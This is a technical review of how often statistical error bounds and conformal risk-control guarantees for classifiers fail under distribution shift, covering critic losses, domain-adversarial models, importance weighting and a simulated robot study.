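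The parallel is inexact because either of two disagreeing measurements may be the wrong one, whereas a violation compares a bound with a nearly known error. Hoeffding's inequality also provides slack that laboratories don't build into their measurements, so excess failures should appear at a smaller nominal probability for an error bound than for a typical measurement. Still, good agreement at 32% or 5% gave almost no information about the rate of extreme failures in measurements, and that lesson carries over to error bounds.

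### Telling a real excess from too few pairs

A calibrated bound can also appear to fail too often at small deltas, because one violation in 90 pairs is a rate of 1.1%. The two kinds of excess can look identical on a single plot, but a researcher can separate them by collecting more data, because more data affects them differently.

An excess that comes from having too few pairs disappears as more are added. A calibrated bound at delta = 0.01 averages 0.9 violations per benchmark of 90 pairs, and its observed rate approaches 1% as pairs accumulate. The mixture with 10-point shortfalls, at the largest possible variance, averages 3.8 violations, and its rate approaches 4.2%. The difference is easy to miss with only 90 pairs. If the pairs are independent and exactly nine have a shortfall, only about 56% of benchmarks reach the four violations needed for significance. With 900 pairs, the expected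 counts are 9 and 38, which are easy to tell apart.

Adding test images to the existing pairs is often easier than adding new pairs, because it requires no new shifts or models. If no pair has a shortfall, the theorem limits the expected count at delta = 0.01 to 0.9, however many images there are. In the mixture, increasing the number of images on each side from 1,000 to 10,000 raises the expected count from 3.8 to 9 at delta = 0.01, and from 1.7 to 9 at delta = 0.001.

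The same comparison can be made without new data on a benchmark that already has large test sets. The researcher computes every bound on random subsets of, say, 500, 2,000 and 8,000 images per side, keeping the critics fixed and measuring the true error on all the labelled target images. If the count at a small delta rises with subset size and then levels off, shortfalls are the likely cause, and the level it reaches estimates how many pairs have a shortfall.

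## How the critic comes to underestimate the error

A critic can miss the largest possible discrepancy without causing a violation. In the tumour example, the true labels' discrepancy is 12 percentage points. If the best linear critic could reach 25 points and training finds one that reaches 22, the bound is 3 points lower than it could be, but the trained critic's discrepancy is still 10 points above the true labels' discrepancy. There is a shortfall only if the trained critic's discrepancy is below 12 points.

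The shortfall has two parts:

shortfall = (true labels - best critic) + (best critic - trained critic).

Each name stands for that classifier's discrepancy with the evaluated model, and the best critic is the one with the largest discrepancy in the class that training searches. The first part is negative if the best critic has a larger discrepancy than the true labels. It depends on the target images and on what information the critics receive. The second part is never negative and depends on the surrogate loss and how well training minimises it. Marchant and colleagues similarly list the critics' expressiveness, the surrogate and the optimisation as the factors that decide whether the critic assumption holds.

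### The loss that trains the critic

A count of disagreements usually stays the same when a critic's weights change slightly, so gradients give training no direction to follow. Researchers therefore minimise smooth losses. On source images they use cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the critic gives to the classifier's label. On target images they need a loss that falls as the critic moves away from that label. Rosenfeld and Garg proposed

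log(1 + exp(s - m)),

where s is the critic's logit for the classifier's label and m is the average of its logits for the other classes. The replacement from Marchant and colleagues is

-log(1 - q),

where q is the critic's softmax probability for the classifier's label.

These losses should ideally train the critic to disagree with the classifier wherever the target density is higher than the source density, because disagreeing there increases its discrepancy. For example, if a group of similar images makes up 30% of the target and 21% of the source, a critic that disagrees with the classifier on the whole group adds 0.30 - 0.21 = 0.09 to its discrepancy, while one that agrees adds nothing.

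Marchant and colleagues prove in their Theorem 4 that the 2023 loss leads to a different rule when there are more than two classes. With K classes, the critic that minimises this loss wrongly agrees with the classifier when the source-to-target density ratio is between K/(2K - 2) and 1. For ten classes, this range is 0.56 to 1. The group above has a ratio of 0.7, so the critic agrees there and loses the 0.09. It gives the classifier's label a probability of 14.3% and each of the other nine labels 9.5%.

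The critic underestimates the error because its two losses respond unequally to the same change in a logit. Suppose a critic gives ten classes equal logits. Raising the logit for the classifier's label lowers the cross-entropy at a rate of 0.9 per source image, but raises the disagreement loss at a rate of only 0.5 per target image. With samples of equal size, 0.56 source images therefore offset one target image, when it should take one source image.

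In Theorem 4, delta measures how far the density ratio lies inside the range, not the failure probability. The theorem's lower limit on the lost discrepancy doesn't account for how many images lie in the range, so subtracting the two shares, as in the example, gives a more reliable figure.

The range depends on a constant that the papers treat inconsistently. Rosenfeld and Garg define their loss with a factor of 1/ln 2, about 1.44, in front. They omit it when they compare losses in an appendix, and Marchant and colleagues omit it throughout. Repeating the calculation with the factor changes the density ratio above which the critic agrees, which should be 1:

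| classes | ratio without the factor | ratio with the factor |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.44 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.08 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.51 | 0.73 |

With the factor, a ten-class critic would correctly disagree on the group in the example, but a critic with two or three classes would disagree too readily, which also reduces the discrepancy.

Without the factor, the 2023 loss and its replacement are identical for two classes, as Marchant and colleagues note, so switching to the new one would not help the tumour classifier. Theorem 4 also lets critics choose each image's label separately. The critics in the error-bound experiments are linear and must use one set of weights for all images, so the theorem shows that the 2023 loss can go wrong but not how much discrepancy these critics miss because of it.

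### Whether the replacement loss is better

Marchant and colleagues state that their surrogate is Bayes consistent, meaning that as a critic's surrogate loss approaches its lowest possible value, its discrepancy approaches the largest possible value. Their proof appears to have a gap when there are more than two classes. It relies on the critic agreeing with the classifier only when it gives the classifier's label a probability above one half, which is true only for two classes. The new loss determines the probability of that label but not how the other classes share the rest. For the group in the example, the loss is lowest when the label's probability is 0.21/(0.21 + 0.30), or 0.41. If the other nine classes share the remaining 0.59 equally, each gets 0.065, so the critic agrees with the classifier even though its surrogate loss is as low as possible.

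Rosenfeld and Garg had raised a related objection in 2023, against a loss from Pagliardini and colleagues. As they write it, that loss is

log(1 + exp(s) / (sum of exp(logit) over the other classes)),

which is algebraically the same as -log(1 - q). They object that a critic can make it very small while still agreeing with the classifier. In their own comparison, the 2023 loss produced a significantly larger average discrepancy on held-out data (p = 0.009), although the other loss did very well on some shifts.

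In the 2025 replication, the new loss gave the larger discrepancy for almost 80% of the pairs, which conflicts with the earlier comparison. A signed-rank test on the replication results gives p = 1.8 × 10^-11, though it treats the pairs as independent. Marchant and colleagues do not discuss the earlier comparison, so the reason for the conflict is unclear.

The new loss may work well in practice because it raises the logits of classes other than the classifier's label in proportion to their current probabilities, so the most probable of them gains most. The 2023 loss raises them all equally. Favoring the most probable class is an efficient way to make the critic disagree, since only one class needs to overtake the classifier's label. It also makes the critic less likely to split probability evenly among the other classes, which is the case where the proof fails.

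A third loss gives clearer evidence that the choice of loss matters. This loss, which Ginsberg and colleagues proposed for detecting harmful shifts, averages the cross-entropy over all the other classes. By Theorem 4, its critic wrongly agrees at density ratios from 1/(K - 1) to 1, or 0.11 to 1 for ten classes. On the 17 unaltered shifts that Marchant and colleagues list individually, the average discrepancy was about 0.20 with Ginsberg and colleagues' loss, 0.46 with the 2023 loss and 0.60 with the new one. The bound failed on five, none and one of these shifts, respectively.

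The new loss also helped nonlinear critics. Marchant and colleagues used decision-tree critics to detect a shift between groups of heart patients, with five classes of disease severity. With ten target patients, the area under the ROC curve (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) was 0.91 with the new loss, compared with 0.82 with Ginsberg and colleagues' loss.

The new loss failed once, on the dataset of 13 object categories, because it reached a discrepancy of only 0.19. The 2023 loss reached 0.23, and its bound of 48.4% was 1.9 percentage points above the true error. At delta = 0.01, the concentration term exceeds 1.9 points unless each test sample has more than about 32,000 images, so the 2023 critic probably fell short too, and the term made up the difference. Marchant and colleagues' warning about single pairs also applies here, so the result shows that the new loss can do worse, but not that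 it generally does on this kind of data.

### What the critic can see

Even a perfect loss cannot make a critic give different outputs for images that its inputs don't distinguish. A critic that takes only logits as input must give the same output for any two images with the same logits, however different they look.

Suppose the second hospital's stain gives some tumours the same logits as healthy tissue from the first hospital. Images with these logits make up 30% of the source, all of them healthy, and 35% of the target, including missed tumours that amount to 12% of all target images. Within this group, the true labels differ from the classifier's predictions only on the missed tumours, so the group adds 12 points to the true labels' discrepancy. A critic that takes logits as input must disagree with the classifier on the whole group or on none of it. Disagreeing on the whole group adds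 35 - 30 = 5 points, so the critic's discrepancy is 7 points lower than the true labels' if the classifier's other errors are equally common at both hospitals and the critic finds no discrepancy elsewhere. A critic that takes features as input might detect the unfamiliar stain and disagree only on target images.

The same loss of information explains why Rosenfeld and Garg's bounds failed when they kept too few of the features' main directions of variation. Their smallest setting kept one direction in 128, or four for the 512 features of the standard ResNet-18 they used on several datasets. Using the logits lowered the bounds with far fewer failures, probably because logits keep the information that matters most for the network's decisions, which the directions of greatest variation may not.

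More inputs also make overfitting easier. Because logits are linear functions of features, the best critic on features has at least as large a discrepancy as the best critic on logits, but this may not hold for trained critics. A critic that has memorised its training images can disagree with the classifier on nearly all the target images it was trained on but on few new ones. The large drop from training to held-out discrepancy in Rosenfeld and Garg's experiments suggests that this is common. More training images should reduce a shortfall caused by overfitting, but not one caused by missing information.

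Rosenfeld and Garg also looked for a warning sign that doesn't require target labels. They noticed that a critic with enough inputs quickly learns to agree with the classifier on source images, while a critic with too few learns slowly and erratically. From this they built a "validity score":

largest agreement / (first agreement + sum of the absolute changes up to the largest).

Agreement is the share of source images on which the critic matches the classifier, measured after each pass through the data. If agreement goes from 0.80 to 0.90 to 0.95, the score is 0.95/(0.80 + 0.10 + 0.05) = 1. If it goes from 0.60 to 0.90, back to 0.70 and then to 0.95, the score is 0.95/(0.60 + 0.30 + 0.20 + 0.25), or about 0.70.

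In their experiments, the score rose roughly in line with how far the bound was above the true error, and bounds with low scores were often violated. Keeping only the bounds with high scores gave more accurate estimates than the logit bound but reduced coverage somewhat. They describe the score as the first measure they tried and expect others could greatly improve it.

The score measures only agreement on the source, which is its main weakness. In the staining example, a critic that takes logits as input can copy the classifier's decisions almost immediately, so the score would be close to 1 despite a shortfall of 7 points. The score is better at detecting when the critic's inputs carry too little information to reproduce the classifier's decisions than when they carry too little to reveal its mistakes.

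### Giving less weight to overlapping images

Mishra and Liu's method, ODD, deliberately moves the critic away from the largest discrepancy. Where source and target overlap, the source loss pushes the critic to agree with the classifier while the target loss pushes it to disagree. Mishra and Liu argue that this conflict makes training unstable and the critic needlessly pessimistic.

To reduce it, they train a second model, a domain classifier, to tell source images from target images. They then multiply each target image's disagreement loss by the classifier's probability that the image is from the target. An image unlike anything in the source keeps nearly its full weight, and one equally typical of both gets half.

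This changes the point at which the critic disagrees. If the domain classifier is perfect and r is the source-to-target density ratio, the weight is 1/(1 + r). By the calculation behind Theorem 4, without the factor of 1/ln 2, the critic starts to agree when r(1 + r) reaches K/(2K - 2). With ten classes, this happens at r of about 0.40, compared with 0.56 for the unweighted 2023 loss. With two classes, it happens at 0.62 instead of 1, so ODD can lose discrepancy even where the other two losses are identical.

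Mishra and Liu justify the lower discrepancy by also assuming that the classifier's mistakes in the overlap add no more to its target error than to its source error. If so, any rise in error comes from outside the overlap, and the critic can safely agree with the classifier inside it. In their experiments on 4,000 synthetic datasets, each made from two bell-shaped clouds of points, the rise in error within the overlap stayed close to zero.

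The assumption is stronger than it may sound, because it compares shares of all images rather than error rates. Suppose blurry photographs make up 15% of the source and 30% of the target in a ten-class problem, and the classifier gets a fifth of them wrong in both. They add 3 percentage points to its source error and 6 to its target error. The assumption fails because blurry photographs are more common in the target, even though the classifier is no worse at classifying them.

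The density ratio for these photographs is 0.5. A critic trained with the unweighted loss would disagree on them and gain 15 points of discrepancy, far more than the true labels' 3. ODD's critic would agree and gain nothing, which leaves a shortfall of 3 points unless the critic overshoots elsewhere. (With the factor of 1/ln 2, ODD's critic would start to agree at a ratio of 0.52, so it would just manage to disagree here.)

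An imperfect domain classifier can add to the problem. If it mistakes unfamiliar target images for source images, ODD removes most of the critic's incentive to disagree on those images, where disagreement is most needed. Mishra and Liu suspect that overestimating the overlap in this way explains ODD's excess violations, but they do not test this directly.

Mishra and Liu's measurements show that such mistakes are possible. On held-out data from a few of the datasets, domain classifiers of the design they used were right 71% of the time on average, and their probabilities were off by an average of 15 percentage points. Low accuracy alone doesn't prove that a domain classifier is poor, since no classifier can reliably separate two distributions that overlap. Mishra and Liu also tried other network sizes, which barely changed the bound's average distance from the true error. They do not report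 how the violation rate changed, and the earlier results show that a few bounds can fall too far without changing the average much.

### Domain-adversarial training

Domain-adversarial training changes the classifier by making source and target features hard to tell apart. This is meant to make the classifier work equally well on both domains, but it also limits how far any critic can disagree with the classifier.

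Rosenfeld and Garg explain why by turning the critic into a detector. Pick an image from the source or the target with equal probability, guess "target" if the critic disagrees with the classifier, and guess "source" if it agrees. The guess is right with probability

(1 + discrepancy) / 2.

A critic with a discrepancy of 22 points would be right 61% of the time when used as a detector. If training makes the features so similar that no such detector is right more than 55% of the time, no critic on those features can have a discrepancy above 10 points.

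This limit does not apply to the true labels, because they depend on the image rather than on the network's features. If the classifier's error still rises by 12 points, every critic falls short by at least 2 points. This resembles the staining example, except that here training has pushed the source and target images together.

The experiments broadly agree with this prediction, although they also show that training doesn't remove all the useful information. In the 2023 results, a quarter of the logit bounds for these models failed, and those were too low by 5.3 percentage points on average. With critics on features, every bound held, but training had reduced the average margin above the true error to 19 points, compared with 28 for other models.

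A better surrogate loss also recovers some of the missing discrepancy. In the 2025 replication, the logit bound failed on 13 domain-adversarial pairs with the 2023 loss and on 6 with the new loss. The critics had the same inputs in both cases, so the loss or the optimisation must have caused some of the 13 failures. The remaining 6 could come from the limits of the logits or from still imperfect training.

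Overlap weighting is especially risky for domain-adversarial models because their training makes source and target features look alike even when the images differ. The domain classifier then finds more overlap, and ODD puts less weight on disagreement. Mishra and Liu recognise this problem. Their coverage rates imply that with logits, ODD failed on 16 of 60 domain-adversarial pairs and the 2023 bound on 15, while with features, ODD failed on 4 of 60 and the 2023 bound on none. Where both logit bounds failed, the 2023 bound was too low by 5.0 points on average and ODD by 8.2.

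Unlike most sources of a shortfall, this one is easy to anticipate, because users normally know which training method produced their classifier.

### Deliberately altered target data

The argument that nobody chose the true labels to make the classifier wrong is much weaker if someone can choose the target images. Marchant and colleagues tested this case by slightly altering some target images to raise the true error relative to the bound.

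The effect was large even for a mild shift. On a version of the CIFAR-10 photographs with altered colour saturation, attacking half the images raised the classifier's true error from 8.8% to 29.0%. The 2023 bound fell from 15.4% to 14.3%, leaving it below the true error. The bound with the new loss also fell, from 37.6% to 31.6%, but stayed just above the true error.

Across the 17 shifts, each loss had one violation when an eighth of the target images were attacked. With a quarter attacked, the 2023 loss had six violations and the new loss had two. With half attacked, the 2023 loss had violations on more than half of the shifts and the new loss on fewer than a third. Marchant and colleagues write that the new loss had the fewest violations at every level of attack, but this was not true on the unaltered shifts.

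The new loss gave the largest discrepancy of the three losses in about 88% of cases without an attack and in all cases with half the images attacked. The altered images used here were chosen to defeat the new loss, so attacks aimed at the other losses do not explain its advantage. However, its bounds were much higher to begin with. With a quarter of the images attacked, seven of its 17 bounds could not fail because they were still 100%.

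## Violation rates of conformal and risk-control guarantees under shift

The disagreement discrepancy bound takes a fixed classifier and computes a limit on its error. In conformal prediction and risk control, the user instead chooses the limit, alpha, and the method adjusts how the classifier's scores become decisions until the error should stay below alpha. Some of these methods guarantee that the error exceeds alpha with probability at most delta, so researchers can count violations in the same way as for the disagreement discrepancy bound. These methods use no critic, but a shift can still push their violation rate far above delta.

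### Two levels of probability

Suppose the tumour classifier gives every image a score for each label, and the hospital reports each label whose score reaches a threshold. Some images get one label, and a pathologist looks at those that get both. A mistake is now an image whose correct label is missing from the reported set. Lowering the threshold reduces mistakes but makes the sets less useful.

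The hospital chooses the threshold using a calibration sample of labelled images that were not used in training. In ordinary conformal prediction, the probability of a mistake on a new image is at most alpha if that image comes from the same distribution as the calibration sample. This probability is an average over both calibration samples and new images, so some calibration samples produce a threshold with an error rate above alpha.

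*Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (Mandap, Hipolito and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example with one calibration score and one new score, both uniform between 0 and 1. An error occurs when the new score is higher. The average error rate is 1/2, as guaranteed, but if the calibration score is 0.2, the error rate on new cases is 0.8. Half of all calibration scores give an error rate above 1/2.

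A stronger, two-level guarantee keeps the resulting rule's error at or below alpha with probability at least 1 - delta over the calibration sample. A violation is a calibration sample whose rule has a true error above alpha, so delta limits how often violations occur. Such guarantees are called "probably approximately correct" (PAC) or high-probability risk control. They suit a hospital that calibrates once and then uses the same threshold for months.

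### The Beta law and violation counts without a shift

Without a shift, the violation probability has an exact formula. Suppose the hospital sets the threshold so that k of its n calibration images are mistakes. If no two scores are tied, the rule's true error follows a Beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n - k, for any classifier and any data. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (Zwart, 2026) derives this from the fact that a new score is equally likely to take any rank among the calibration scores.

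The probability that the true error exceeds alpha is then the binomial probability of k or fewer mistakes in n cases, where each case has probability alpha of a mistake. To get a two-level guarantee, the hospital picks the largest k for which this probability is at most delta. This reverses Langford's exact bound by fixing the bound and choosing the number of mistakes to match.

Zwart checked the formula by simulating a million calibration samples of each size, with alpha and delta both at 0.10. With 50 calibration points, the results were:

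| method | mistakes allowed in 50 | violation rate over the next 100 cases | violation rate by true error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary conformal prediction | 4 | 39.6% | 43.1% |
| correction based on the Beta law | 1 | 4.8% | 3.4% |
| correction based on the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality | 0 | 1.0% | 0.5% |

In the third column, a violation means more than 10 mistakes in the next 100 cases. The last column comes from the Beta law. The 39.6% is consistent with ordinary conformal prediction, which has no guarantee for individual calibration samples. The Beta correction falls well below 10% because the number of mistakes must be a whole number, and allowing two would raise the last column to 11.2%.

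The gap between the two ways of counting violations can be much larger than it is here. With 500 calibration points, the Beta correction had a violation rate of 9.5% when error was measured on the next 100 cases, but only 0.5% when true error was used. Zwart had tuned the correction to the first definition, which also counts violations caused by chance in the 100 new cases.

Methods with fewer violations produce larger prediction sets. On data about toxic molecules, with two possible labels, the average set had 1.41 labels with ordinary conformal prediction, 1.54 with the Beta correction and 1.78 with the other correction.

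Most methods are less exact than this. *Quantile Risk Control* (Snell, Zollo and colleagues, 2022) bounded the losses on a model's worst cases and counted violations over 1,000 random splits of each dataset at delta = 0.05. For a fixed model and threshold, these bounds failed in at most 0.5% of splits. Bounds on the whole distribution of losses, which fail if they are wrong at any point, failed in up to 4.3%. On another dataset, where the method chose among 500 thresholds, the highest rates were 0.1% for the worst-case loss bounds and 0.7% for the whole-distribution bounds. Snell and colleagues attribute the low rates partly to the correction for many thresholds and partly to the need to cover every possible loss distribution, including ones much worse than those in the data.

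A method that rarely violates its guarantee without a shift can still violate it too often under one. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) evaluates Learn then Test, a method that tests candidate settings and keeps those with significant evidence that their risk is below alpha. Without a shift, the method kept the risk below alpha in nearly 100% of runs even at delta = 0.4, where the guarantee requires only 60%. In one experiment with a shift, however, its risk rose above alpha in later rounds, and the share of runs with risk below alpha fell below the required level.

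### A small rise in error crosses alpha

Calibration is designed to keep the error just below alpha, because a much lower error would mean unnecessarily large prediction sets. As a result, even a small shift can push the error above alpha.

With alpha = 0.10, delta = 0.01 and 1,000 calibration images, the hospital can allow up to 78 mistakes, which gives a violation probability of 0.99%. Over repeated calibration samples, the true error averages 7.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.85 percentage points.

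Now suppose every such rule has an error 3 points higher at the second hospital. A violation there requires a source error above only 7%, and the Beta law puts the probability of that at 85%. The same calculation for other values of delta gives:

| delta | mistakes allowed in 1,000 | average source error | violation probability without a shift | violation probability after a 3-point rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
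| 0.1 | 87 | 8.8% | 9.2% | 98% |
| 0.01 | 78 | 7.9% | 0.99% | 85% |
| 0.001 | 71 | 7.2% | 0.09% | 58% |

Reducing delta by a factor of 100 lowers the average error by only 1.6 points, about half of the rise. The ratio of the violation probability to delta therefore increases from about 10 to 580. A critic's shortfall matters more at small deltas for the same reason.

Smaller rises in error also push the violation probability above delta. At delta = 0.01, a 1-point rise gives a violation probability of 10%, and a 2-point rise gives 44%. With 10,000 calibration images, the hospital can allow 930 mistakes, so the average error is 9.3%, and a 1-point rise gives a violation probability of 86%.

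The disagreement discrepancy bound would tolerate a 3-point shortfall much better, because its concentration term is 10.7 points at delta = 0.01 with 1,000 images on each side. Exact calibration removes this kind of slack, which makes the method more efficient when there is no shift but more likely to violate its guarantee when there is one.

### Enlarging alpha instead

If a user can bound the size of the shift, it is natural to add that bound to alpha, the error limit. In *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization*, Clarke and Stellato (2026) prove such a guarantee for a rule for when to stop an optimisation program early. They measure shift by total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. If this distance between the calibration and deployment distributions is at most rho, alpha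 rises by rho and delta stays the same.

With rho = 0.03, the hospital in the example could claim an error below 13% at the second hospital, still with 99% probability. To keep the limit at 10%, it would calibrate to 7% on its own images and allow 51 mistakes instead of 78. The guarantee holds under the shift in both cases, but with a weaker limit in the first and larger sets in the second.

Clarke and Stellato also add sqrt(ln(2/delta) / (2n)) to alpha to allow for sampling error in the calibration set. With the 100 calibration problems they use in most of their experiments, alpha = 0.05 and delta = 0.01, this raises the error limit to 21% even without a shift, well above the limit of about 11% that the Beta law gives for the same rule.

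Finding rho is harder. At a distance of 0.03, nobody shown a labelled image from one of the two hospitals can guess which hospital it came from with more than 51.5% accuracy. A new scanner would probably make the images much easier to tell apart. The distance could then be close to 1, making the guarantee vacuous even if the classifier's error had hardly changed. Mandap and colleagues prove a similar result for the average error and note that a numerical guarantee requires a justified upper limit on the distance. A small sample from the new setting cannot provide that limit unless the user restricts which distributions are possible.

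### Weighting the calibration data

Importance weighting is meant to correct for the shift rather than adding a safety margin for it. It assumes covariate shift, where only the mix of images changes. An image's weight is its probability density in the target distribution divided by its density in the source distribution.

Suppose faintly stained images make up 20% of the source and 50% of the target. At both hospitals, the reported set misses the correct label for 20% of faint images and 5% of the rest, so the error is 8% on the source and 12.5% on the target. Weighting the source mistakes recovers the target error without any target labels. Among 1,000 source images, there are 40 mistakes on the 200 faint images and 40 on the other 800. Each faint image has a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and each of the others has a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, so the weighted number of mistakes is 40 × 2.5 + 40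 × 0.625 = 125, or 12.5%.

*PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2021) uses the weights for rejection sampling, which keeps each source image with a probability equal to its weight divided by the largest weight. In the example, this keeps all the faint images and a quarter of the others. The remaining 400 or so images behave like a labelled sample from the target, so the exact binomial method applies. The drawback is lost data, since only about 10 of the 1,000 images would remain if the largest weight were 100.

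Almeida, Bravo and colleagues (2025), in *High Probability Risk Control Under Covariate Shift*, keep every source image and multiply its loss by its weight. Weighted losses can take values other than zero and one, so the binomial formula doesn't apply. The paper instead uses a betting-based test, which starts with one unit of imaginary capital and increases it whenever a weighted loss is below alpha. A setting is certified when the capital reaches 1/delta, or 20 units at delta = 0.05. If the true risk is above alpha, this happens with probability at most delta.

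Large weights are a problem for this approach too. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) notes that they can require larger calibration samples, and that truncating them makes the estimate more stable but generally biased.

### Estimated weights

In practice the weights are estimates, and delta doesn't automatically cover their errors. If the hospital estimated that faint images made up 40% of the target when they made up 50%, it would compute an error of 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 5% = 11%, but the true error would be 12.5%. This has the same effect as an unnoticed 1.5-point rise in error, and more labelled source images would not remove it.

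Some guarantees assume that the problem has already been solved. The one in *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026), which holds continuously as calibration data accumulate, assumes that the weights are known. Almeida and colleagues also assume that their estimates are accurate.

Park and colleagues instead replace each weight with an interval and calibrate for the worst combination of weights within the intervals. If the intervals contain all the true weights with probability at least 1 - delta_w, the total failure probability is at most delta + delta_w. But the intervals rely on the densities being smooth. Almeida and colleagues decided against this approach because they found no theoretical guidance for choosing the smoothness constant or the number of bins.

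Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. *Prediction Sets Adaptive to Unknown Covariate Shift* (2022) shows that two-level guarantees are uninformative if the covariate shift is completely unknown.

Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, measured how much the uncertainty in the weights can cost. Their system may decline to answer some questions, but it has to answer at least a set share of them, with at most a share alpha of its answers wrong. It either certifies both conditions or refuses to certify. In an audit of 1,024 synthetic settings, the results were:

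| treatment of the weights | settings certified | settings with significantly too many violations |
|---|---|---|
| exact weights known | 583 | 0 |
| estimated weights, with an allowance for their error | 8 | 0 |
| estimated weights treated as exact | – | 662 |

Treating the estimates as exact led to significantly too many violations in 65% of the settings, even after correcting for multiple testing. Allowing for estimation error removed the violations, but the method then certified fewer than 1% of the settings. A refusal to certify can't be a violation, so the second row shows no violations partly because the method rarely certified anything, much as a vacuous bound is never violated. The version in the last row had no formal guarantee for both conditions together, so its violations don't contradict any theorem.

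### Tests on fraud data and images

Park and colleagues tested their method on nine shifts built from DomainNet (photographs, drawings and other pictures) and ImageNet (photographs). In some shifts, the model was trained on a broad mix of images and tested on only a narrow part of it. In others, the target images had artificial corruptions or adversarial changes. With alpha at 0.10, their method kept the error below the limit on all nine shifts, while unweighted calibration and an earlier weighted conformal method did not.

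Nine successes are encouraging but limited evidence. If the shifts were independent draws from some population, the method could still fail on up to 28% of that population, at 95% confidence. The comparison also puts the earlier weighted method at a disadvantage, because that method bounds only the average error. Even without a shift, the error rate of ordinary conformal prediction exceeds alpha for 48% of calibration samples of 1,000 images.

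Almeida and colleagues ran two larger tests, each with 1,000 random subsamples of the source data and delta = 0.05. In the first, on fraud detection, the aim was to flag at most 5% of legitimate cases. They split the customers in a public dataset into low, medium and high credit risk groups, in a way that guaranteed covariate shift. Each group served in turn as the target, with the other two as the source.

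Almeida and colleagues report the 95th percentile of the error over the 1,000 runs rather than a violation rate. The violation rate is at most 5% exactly when this percentile is at or below the limit, alpha. Without weights, calibration was too cautious for the low and medium groups, but for the high group the 95th percentile was about twice the limit. With weights, both the betting method and rejection sampling stayed within the limit in nearly all cases. The exception was the medium group, where the 95th percentile was about 0.25 percentage points too high, which they attribute to errors in the estimated weights.

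Even an excess this small could correspond to a high violation rate. If the error were normally distributed over the runs, about 26% of runs would be violations with a standard deviation of 0.25 points, and about 64% with a standard deviation of 0.125 points. A percentile shows how far the error exceeds alpha in a bad run, but not how many runs have an error above alpha.

The second test used the six kinds of picture in DomainNet, with all six together as the source and each one in turn as the target. The aim was to miss the correct label for at most 10% of images. The 95th percentile of the error stayed within this limit for only two targets, photographs and quick sketches. For the other four, weighting brought the error closer to the limit but not below it.

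Almeida and colleagues conclude that covariate shift did not hold here. They had estimated the weights from the model's predicted class scores, because estimates from whole images are unstable. A painting therefore got the same weight as any other picture with the same scores, even if the model was much more likely to be wrong about the painting. These weights can correct for a change in how often each pattern of scores occurs, but not for a change in how often the model is wrong when it gives those scores.

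The betting method gave smaller sets than rejection sampling in this test, but Almeida and colleagues warn that such efficiency can make violations worse when the covariate shift assumption fails. Rejection sampling is more conservative because it discards data, which can hide part of the error that the weights fail to correct.

### A robot study with no promised rate

*BOKBO* (Singh, Happi et al., 2026) applies conformal risk control to a simulated robot arm. The robot's control model proposes one action, random noise turns it into several candidates, and a scoring system picks the best. BOKBO then either executes that action or abstains. An action counts as unsafe mainly if it uses much more force than expert demonstrations of the same task. The target is for at most 5% of executed actions to be unsafe.

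Singh and colleagues calibrated the rule with noise levels from 0.02 to 0.20 and recorded the share of random data splits in which the unsafe rate on test data stayed within 5%:

| test condition | splits within the limit | median unsafe rate | share of actions executed |
|---|---|---|---|
| same conditions as calibration | 86% | 2.7% | 78% |
| more random variation in the model's actions | 81% | 4.1% | 71% |
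| different objects | 78% | 3.8% | 69% |
| different set of tasks | 79% | 4.4% | 72% |
| noise level of 0.25 | 34% | 8.7% | 84% |

Noise only slightly outside the calibrated range pushed the median unsafe rate over the limit, from 4.4% at a noise level of 0.20 to 5.4% at 0.21 and 6.3% at 0.22. At 0.25, the robot abstained less often than under the original conditions, even though its actions were more dangerous.

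The fall from 86% to 34% is large, but neither figure can be compared with a promised level, because the paper's theorem contains no delta. The theorem is about the probability that a single executed action is unsafe, averaged over calibration samples. Singh and colleagues describe the limit as "honored" in the first four conditions, which seems to mean only that the median unsafe rate was below 5%. The rate could still have exceeded the limit in almost half of the splits.

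Small test sets probably explain some of the 14% of splits that failed under the original conditions. The sample sizes in the paper imply about 75 test decisions per split, of which the robot executed about 58, so three unsafe actions were enough to exceed the 5% limit. If the true unsafe rate were 3.1%, a split would have three or more unsafe actions by chance 27% of the time. In an experiment with five times as many decisions, 94% of splits stayed within the limit.

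The theorem's bound is also stronger than the calibration rule supports. The theorem bounds the share of executed actions that are unsafe, but the rule limits only the share of all decisions that are both executed and unsafe. If the robot executes 78% of its actions and 5% of all decisions are both executed and unsafe, then 6.4% of the executed actions are unsafe. The standard proof that Singh and colleagues cite applies only to the share of all decisions, so the 5% limit on executed actions has no proof even without a shift.

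## Ways to reduce or account for excess violations

If a bound fails more often than delta allows, a user can raise the bound, report a larger failure probability, or collect labels from the target distribution. Better surrogate losses and critics with richer inputs also help by reducing how far the bound falls below the true error, but neither rules out a shortfall on the next shift.

### Margins learned from other shifts

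The simplest way to raise an estimate is to add a margin that would have been large enough on earlier shifts. This requires labelled results from those shifts but no labels from the new one. Rosenfeld and Garg adjusted the confidence-based estimates this way, leaving out one dataset at a time.

One of those estimates, ATC (the thresholded-confidence method of Garg and colleagues), sets a threshold so that the share of source images scoring below it equals the source error, then counts the target images scoring below it. Another, COT (confidence optimal transport), measures how far the scores on target images lie from the labels of source images. Rosenfeld and Garg also adjusted their own bound after removing its concentration term. The table shows the implied violations in 90 pairs after they added a learned constant, with the mean absolute error in brackets.

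| estimate | 10% violations allowed | 5% allowed | 1% allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| shifted ATC | 9 (0.117) | 5 (0.150) | 2 (0.309) |
| shifted COT | 11 (0.115) | 5 (0.140) | 4 (0.232) |
| shifted disagreement bound, no concentration term | 10 (0.159) | 6 (0.169) | 1 (0.197) |

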